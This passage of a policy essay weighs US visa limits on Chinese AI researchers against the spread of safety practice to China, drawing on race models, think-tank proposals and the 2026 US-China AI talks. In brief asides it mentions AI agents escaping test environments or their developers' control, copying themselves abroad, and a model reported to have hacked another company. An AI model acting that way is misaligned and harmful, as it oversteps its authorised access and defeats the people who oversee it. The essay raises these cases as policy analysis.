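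*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives further examples. A developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to do better on it. Research into how models work inside, which aims to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are particularly useful to Chinese developers, who are short of chips. Developers can use human feedback to train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as to value freedom.

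Safety is hard even to measure separately from capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models on common safety benchmarks and found that many of the scores rose with general capability. A developer could therefore report a safer model after only making it larger. The models tested are now old, but it is still hard to tell whether a shared technique mainly improves safety.

Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of 100 Chinese researchers in America, suggests a rough test in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If "25% safer" means that the chance of a disaster falls by a quarter, the technique reduces the danger overall unless the extra capability raises that chance by more than a third.

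The test is sensible, but nobody can measure either quantity. It also works for techniques but not for people, since an American official preparing to meet Chinese counterparts can decide which technique to discuss, while Ning would take home everything she knew.

Bucknall and colleagues considered which subjects would suit such meetings. They asked whether cooperation could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

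| Area | Example | What could go wrong | How hard to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident and who must hear of it | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies | Easier |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computers for safety research | A partner uses them to build stronger models | Harder |
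| Evaluations | Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Ways of getting a model's best performance also improve the model | Harder |

They chose these four areas because governments or researchers had already proposed or begun cooperation on them, so other areas may be better candidates. They compared only the areas' risks and left the benefits to later work.

Their results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to replace returnees with official exchanges. Protocols are easy to share because they contain what both sides already know, so a document is enough to get them to Beijing. But experience seems to matter most in testing for dangerous abilities, one of the two areas they consider harder to share. They illustrate this difficulty with the instruction to think step by step, which helped testers find out what a model could do but also made it better at many tasks, so developers built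 the instruction into their products.

The best precedent for sharing safety methods with a rival comes from nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a warhead without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. But RAND points out that the United States did not share them with Pakistan, partly because it feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, a Chinese general might use an AI system for something more dangerous because he trusts it after it has passed American-style tests.

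Official channels are growing. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). An incident channel is the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider easier to share. American officials could use it to warn Beijing that an American model had escaped from a test environment, but Chinese engineers won't learn from it how to build a better test environment.

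According to Bucknall and colleagues, China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans write most of their papers without foreign co-authors. If the visa rules make it harder for Chinese collaborators to visit, the rules may weaken one of the few existing ways to share safety research.

### Would an accident in China harm everyone?

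Better safety practice in China matters much more to Americans if an accident there could harm them. A faulty diagnostic system in a Chengdu hospital would mainly harm patients there, but an AI agent that escaped its developer's control and copied itself onto computers abroad could harm people anywhere, including the United States.

Chinese AI models could harm people outside China even without runaway AI. Anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models, so a weak safeguard in one of Moonshot's Kimi models could help a criminal in Ohio. Americans therefore have a reason to want Moonshot to test its models well, even if they care only about other Americans.

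*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower racing to develop AI that surpasses the best human scientists. The follower starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. Safety research in each country gradually lowers the chance of catastrophe there. Gan chose many of the inputs, including a 75% chance of catastrophe for a single country developing at full speed, so the results illustrate how the choices interact and are not forecasts.

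The value of spreading safety methods in this model depends greatly on when the danger ends. Gan first assumes that all danger ends when either country finishes, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe is 29%, compared with 80% in a full-speed race. He then assumes that the follower remains dangerous until it finishes too. With the same pause, the chance is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader normally would, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower research but adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

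If American companies could make Chinese AI harmless as soon as they won the race, Chinese safety practice would matter only until then. Otherwise, an American lead might do little good unless Chinese developers also worked safely. The second case seems more realistic, because nobody has explained how an American company could safely stop every Chinese developer from finishing its own system.

### Would American companies spend a longer lead on safety?

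The model also contains the best argument for limiting what China learns. When Gan halves the rate at which the leader's know-how reaches the follower, the leader can pause for about 15 months instead of 12 before the follower overtakes it. The chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%, assuming the danger ends when either country finishes. More than half of that improvement comes from the longer pause.

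Visa rules alone could not halve the flow of know-how to China, because papers, open models and stolen files would still get there and the proclamation affects few AI researchers. China might also replace what it lost. Gan considered a follower that got only 41% of its initial progress from the leader and made up the difference with its own research. It caught up with a paused leader in 7.6 months instead of 12. If refusing students builds up research in China, it could leave the United States with less time to pause, even though fewer ideas reach China.

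RAND makes a related argument, without a model, that a technical lead of even a few months could be important if AI progress becomes much faster. But a lead helps safety only if the companies with the lead slow down, and American companies are also racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a companion model of three competing laboratories. They finish in 18 months when they compete, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen in their joint interest. They go faster when competing because each gets the whole benefit of arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds.

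Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. It therefore does not slow them down in Gan's second model. The companies would probably use an extra month's lead over China mostly to build stronger models unless the government required otherwise. Someone who supports the proclamation for the sake of AI safety should also want a rule that makes American companies use the extra time for safety.

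Chinese safety researchers might also add delay by helping an agreement to pause last longer. In Gan's two-country model, such an agreement eventually fails because growing computing power makes secret cheating quicker and harder to respond to. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months instead of 18.9. China would need capable safety researchers to keep that commitment, and returnees could be among them.

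### Is a slower rival a safer one?

Delaying China might give its developers more time to test, or it might make them cut corners to catch up. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use a theoretical model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* to work out when each would happen. In their model, a rival deploys a dangerous technology early only when it is both close behind and very hostile. Such a rival becomes less reckless if it catches up.

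Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so China is close behind. Under this model of the race, if relations are very hostile, a small delay would make matters worse, and a delay would help only if it were large enough to put victory out of China's reach. The visa rules could produce at most a small delay.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar idea on people. They paired volunteers and had them choose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate gain but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or after their opponent had chosen it.

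This is weak evidence about China. The experiment did not support its preregistered predictions, and the researchers found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards. The effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses, while the effect of the opponent's last choice was significant in both. If governments behave at all like these players, how carefully American companies develop AI may affect Chinese caution more than a few months' difference in the race does.

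Beliefs about the danger can also change how rivals behave. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a risk. When that risk is low, the firms can race, and no lasting joint slowdown is possible. When it is high enough, endless racing no longer makes sense for either firm. A returnee who runs a convincing test and shows her managers that their AI model is dangerous could therefore make that model safer and also give her company, and perhaps her government, a selfish reason to slow down.

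## Who argues for restriction, and who for openness?

People who argue about visas for Chinese students often want different things. One congressman fears that China's army will get American research, while another cares only whether foreign engineers lower American pay. People who worry about dangerous AI also disagree with each other, and their best-known proposals concern laboratories and diplomacy, not visas.

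### Protecting research from China

Rubio gave few reasons when he threatened to revoke Chinese students' visas in May 2025. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had given more reasons that March in letters to six universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. He called the student visa system a "Trojan horse for Beijing" and asked what research the universities' Chinese students did and who paid for them. Also in March, Republican congressman Riley Moore introduced the Stop CCP VISAs Act, which would deny visas to all Chinese students. He argued that the United States had invited the Chinese Communist Party to spy on its military and steal its intellectual property.

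Moolenaar's questions make sense if some students are dangerous and their universities know enough to identify them. Moore's ban makes sense only if the harm from a few dangerous students outweighs the good that all the others do.

KrASIA quotes Sheehan as saying that nobody can know what percentage of Chinese researchers are committing economic espionage. But he estimates that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine thefts that could match that contribution. This argument works well against someone who wants America to be as strong as possible, but less well against someone who mainly wants China to be weak, because one stolen design could help China a lot while doing very little harm to American research.

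### Protecting American jobs

Supporters of the H-1B fee, such as Fishman of the Center for Immigration Studies, want to stop employers from replacing Americans with cheaper foreign workers, and they seldom mention China. Their case depends mostly on whether foreign workers earn less than Americans for the same work, as Borjas found. If AI companies pay Ning as much as an American, a fee on hiring her doesn't protect anyone's wages, though she might still take a job that an American wanted.

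Their opponents also argue mostly about the economy. Anderson, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the measures of September 2026 as restrictions on businesses hiring skilled foreigners. Neither side's argument depends on where workers come from or where they go next, so Fishman would object to a low-paid engineer from Canada as much as to one from China.

This makes labour restrictionists awkward allies for Moolenaar. If Ning can't get a work visa and takes her American doctorate to Beijing, the restrictionists have protected a job in California, but Moolenaar should be alarmed.

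### Keeping researchers in America

Amy Zegart, who studied DeepSeek's authors, used to favour protecting American technology more tightly. In a podcast recorded in July 2025, she explained why DeepSeek had changed her mind (Economy and Zegart, 2025). She now thinks AI knowledge will always spread because, unlike nuclear material, much of it is "right inside people's heads".

A restrictionist could draw the opposite conclusion. If the knowledge is in people's heads, the government should be careful about whose heads it gets into. Zegart's answer is that China no longer needs American training. She says 98% of the DeepSeek authors she could trace had significant training in China, while the United States relies much more on foreigners in science and technology. Visa limits would therefore hurt America more. (Early in the interview she also says that DeepSeek's researchers did not train in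 the United States, which is too strong, since 49 of them had American affiliations.)

She wants the United States to compete harder for foreign researchers, teach mathematics better in schools and work more closely with allies. She also wants the government to provide universities with computing power. Princeton had to draw on its endowment to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips in a year when Meta bought 350,000. A visa is less attractive to a student like Ning if her university can't afford the chips she needs for her experiments.

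Sheehan proposes making it easier for Chinese nationals with doctorates to work in the United States. The Institute for Progress argues for keeping OPT affordable, and NAFSA and several university associations have opposed the four-year limit and the OPT fee. Zwetsloot and colleagues at CSET accept more screening but want officials to consider an applicant's laboratory as well as her university.

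All of them depend on the claim that most Chinese researchers will stay if the rules let them. The record supports this, but students' attitudes may be changing. A Chinese student at Princeton told KrASIA that working at the frontier of AI was possible in China too, and was considering a job at ByteDance. A doctoral student at the University of Texas thought that 70% of the Chinese AI researchers around them stayed and 30% returned. The 30% figure is one person's impression, but it is three times the return rate that Sheehan and Zhuang measured.

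Another of KrASIA's students, at the University of Florida, researches advanced sensors with military uses and was debating whether to seek permanent residence and work for an American defence company. Moore would not have admitted this student, while Sheehan would presumably make it easier for the student to stay so that the American company benefits.

### What Trump, the companies and Beijing want

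Trump has treated students as part of his dealings with China and as a source of revenue for colleges. In November 2025 he told Laura Ingraham of Fox News that halving the number of foreign students would put half of America's colleges out of business. This is a large exaggeration, since foreigners make up only about 6% of students in American higher education, but some universities depend heavily on their fees. In the same interview he defended the H-1B visa, saying America lacked certain skills, two months after he imposed a $100,000 fee on it.

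The biggest AI companies want foreign staff and can afford to pay visa fees for them. When Trump announced the H-1B fee, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that financial incentives seemed to him a good way to bring in the smartest people. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told employees that the company would keep sponsoring H-1B workers and pay the fees. The US Chamber of Commerce, which also represents much smaller businesses, challenged the fee in court.

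Chipmakers have a second interest in this debate because they sell to China. Huang has said that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and argues that America should want them to build on American technology. That depends on Chinese companies continuing to buy American chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that he sees few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy with a licence, while Chinese companies try to develop their own. In November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to limit Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad.

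Beijing objects to the visa rules on different grounds. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that after DHS published the four-year limit in July 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it a "discriminatory move targeting certain countries" and said that China reserved the right to respond. The rule did give Chinese journalists shorter stays than other foreigners, but its limit on students applied to every nationality. Lin also said that restricting exchanges between the two peoples served nobody's interest. The Chinese government doesn't apply that principle consistently, as it has since tightened its own limits on foreign travel by leading AI staff.

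### Secrecy or exchange?

Among people worried about AI risk, the best-known case for secrecy is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that American AI companies protected their secrets so badly that they were in effect handing them to the Chinese government. He wanted the companies to vet staff strictly and develop their most important systems in secure facilities. He thought a healthy American lead would leave time to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on alignment.

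His essay is mainly about security inside companies, but strict vetting would probably keep many Chinese nationals off the most advanced projects, whatever visa they held. The argument depends on American companies using their lead to be careful.

Others have since argued for a longer lead for different reasons. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Bessent called a longer lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. That lead would be valuable even if American companies never paused. He had also said in September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, so he does not seem to expect the companies to use the lead as Aschenbrenner hoped.

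In *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and Werner doubt that an American lead is enough. They argue that powerful AI takes scale and skill, that China already has more than enough skilled engineers, and that the United States can't keep China short of computing power forever. They conclude that China will have advanced AI sooner or later, even if American systems stay ahead, so the two countries should compete while working together to prevent disasters.

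They also worry about how Chinese leaders see American ambitions. If those leaders came to believe that American AI threatened the Communist Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety to catch up, or even start a war. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Chinese leaders and to make any agreement verifiable by tracking the use of computing power. They accept that safety and capabilities are too closely connected for America to share everything about safety and nothing about capabilities.

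In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment makes the narrower proposal that the US and Chinese governments discuss how to test models for extreme risks. In his view, American experts could explain how to organise red-teaming, but shouldn't reveal how they try to get sensitive data out of models or share biological knowledge that would increase the danger. He also opposes easing limits on chips in return for Chinese safety promises.

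His proposal depends on China now taking extreme risks seriously. His best evidence is that Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its own tests for such risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to Anthropic's. This shows that one state-backed laboratory takes the risks seriously, but not that Chinese officials or companies do.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls for the most openness about safety. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and controlling AI models. It thinks America might gain from publishing some of this research even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers would be less likely to lose control of their systems. People worldwide could also benefit when Chinese open-weight models used the methods.

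The Center's case depends on the claim that alignment techniques give no country or company a long-term competitive advantage. This claim is doubtful for training on human feedback, which has commercial value. It is more plausible for a method that stops an AI agent from escaping a test environment, since few customers would notice it. The Center limits its proposal to alignment and control, and says American companies have every right to guard their other technology.

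Some American AI companies have moved towards cooperation. According to the Center, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. An international agreement to slow development would need Chinese developers to take part, and probably Chinese experts who could check that they were complying.

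### Two debates that seldom meet

The supposed trade-off between slowing Chinese AI and spreading safety methods joins two debates that people usually hold separately, one about visas and one about sharing safety research. The case for sharing safety research could also be a case against visa limits, but neither Brundage and Werner nor Singer mention visas in their essays, and none of the Center for American Progress' five proposals for the talks with China concerns visas. Zegart, NAFSA and the Institute for Progress defend foreign students mainly because they benefit American science, universities or companies. Someone may well have argued that visa limits withhold safety practice from China, but it isn't a standard argument in either debate.

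Sheehan comes closest to taking part in both debates, because he wants to keep Chinese researchers in America and also proposes "AI safety in parallel", a modest form of American and Chinese work on safety. But he would make it easier for Chinese doctoral graduates to work in America, so fewer would take their experience to China.

The Center for American Progress quotes a related argument from Helen Toner, who directs CSET, that a "huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. Toner was discussing what the United States should tell China about an OpenAI model that had hacked another company, but an engineer who returned to Beijing after working on an American safety team could also share this kind of information.

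Universities probably don't make the argument for a political reason. A university president who told Congress that some Chinese students would go home and help Chinese AI companies, even with safety, would confirm what Moolenaar fears. It is much easier to say that the students will stay and start companies in California. The argument is also difficult for people concerned with AI risk, because returning students take home knowledge of capabilities too.

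### Proposals in the middle

Several proposals try to protect American secrets without keeping out most Chinese researchers. The table compares how well each might do that and how much hands-on safety experience could reach China.

| Proposal | Protects American secrets? | Spreads safety experience to China? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening each applicant's project | Partly | Yes, if safety projects pass and some people return |
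| Tighter security inside AI companies | Yes, against thieves of any nationality | Little, if Chinese staff can't join safety teams |
| Visas for safety researchers | Only if officers can tell who works on safety | Yes, if some of them return |
| Placements and meetings in third countries | Mostly | A lot from long placements, little from short meetings |
| Government talks | Yes, if officials choose carefully what to share | Very little so far |

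US export law already provides a model for screening by project. It treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may need a licence, but exempts most research meant for publication. But Ning's project could change several times in six years. An officer might also mistake safety work for something dangerous, since a proposal to test how well a model can break into computers sounds like a proposal to build a weapon.

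Tighter security inside AI companies would have done more than a visa rule to stop Linwei Ding, and it needn't exclude anyone by nationality. But if companies also kept their safety methods secret, Chinese colleagues and outside researchers would learn less about them. A company could combine Aschenbrenner's proposal with the Center for American Progress's by closely guarding its model weights and training methods while publishing what it learned about keeping models under control.

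A visa for safety researchers would be the most direct way to reduce the trade-off, but the government would have to define safety research. Under a loose definition, every applicant in machine learning would present their work as safety research, while a strict one could exclude people like Yang Yaodong, who turned to alignment only after his doctorate. The visa would also do little for Chinese developers if everyone who got one stayed in America. A one-year J-1 placement with a university group that tests models might therefore work better than a doctorate, because a visiting researcher with a job in Shanghai has a reason to return.

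Meetings in third countries avoid American visas. Singer convenes similar unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, though their value doesn't depend on where they take place. A few months on a testing team in London or Singapore would teach practical skills much better than a conference. Because of China's travel limits, students would be easier to send than senior engineers.

### The US-China talks on AI

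The two governments' first AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the delegations, with the US sending technical experts and China sending political and foreign policy officials. Singer says the Chinese delegates wanted America to lift its export controls. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as climate talks once had, while the Americans saw them as a channel for managing risk.

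Trump and Xi agreed to try AI talks again when they met in Beijing in May 2026. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry discussed the plan publicly on May 19. According to Semafor, support in Washington for the talks did not follow party lines, and even some supporters were wary of trusting China. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* welcomed the talks as a way to keep dangerous models from terrorists. An AI policy group with a different outlook also welcomed them, as Rocco announced in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Welcomes U.S.-China AI Safety Talks*.

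Expectations for the first meeting were low. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. According to the Center for American Progress, Chinese state television had set out two conditions: the United States should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules would apply equally to its own companies.

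Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent called the talks successful and said the two sides would meet again, but gave no further details. China's commerce ministry later described the talks as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) lists what the ministry said the wider talks covered, including tariffs and new councils on trade and investment, but reports no specific result on AI.

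The main result came a few days later, at Trump's summit with Xi in Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent had focused on the channel at the first meeting, in New York, so it is reasonable to credit that meeting with it. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) shows that Beijing also publicly welcomed the dialogue.

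The five results that the Center for American Progress had wanted from September are a useful measure of how far the talks have gone.

| What the Center wanted | Position after the November summit |
|---|---|
| A channel for urgent safety warnings | Agreed in principle |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" | None announced |
| A working group on slowing AI development | A broader dialogue on risks and benefits |
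| A declaration that alignment and control research should be public | None announced |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | None announced, but Bessent reported an agreement on military AI |

In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because an AI agent that breaks into a Chinese power company by accident could look like an American attack, and a phone call helps only if the person who answers knows enough to tell the difference.

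*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that China has not publicly set out clear aims for the talks, which leaves the United States to shape much of the agenda.

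Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. That agreement does not spread methods for testing AI models. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology.

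The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither Bessent nor the Chinese foreign ministry has named researcher visas as a subject for the AI dialogue. Visas would fit easily, since the AI talks began inside trade negotiations and Trump has already bargained with student numbers there.
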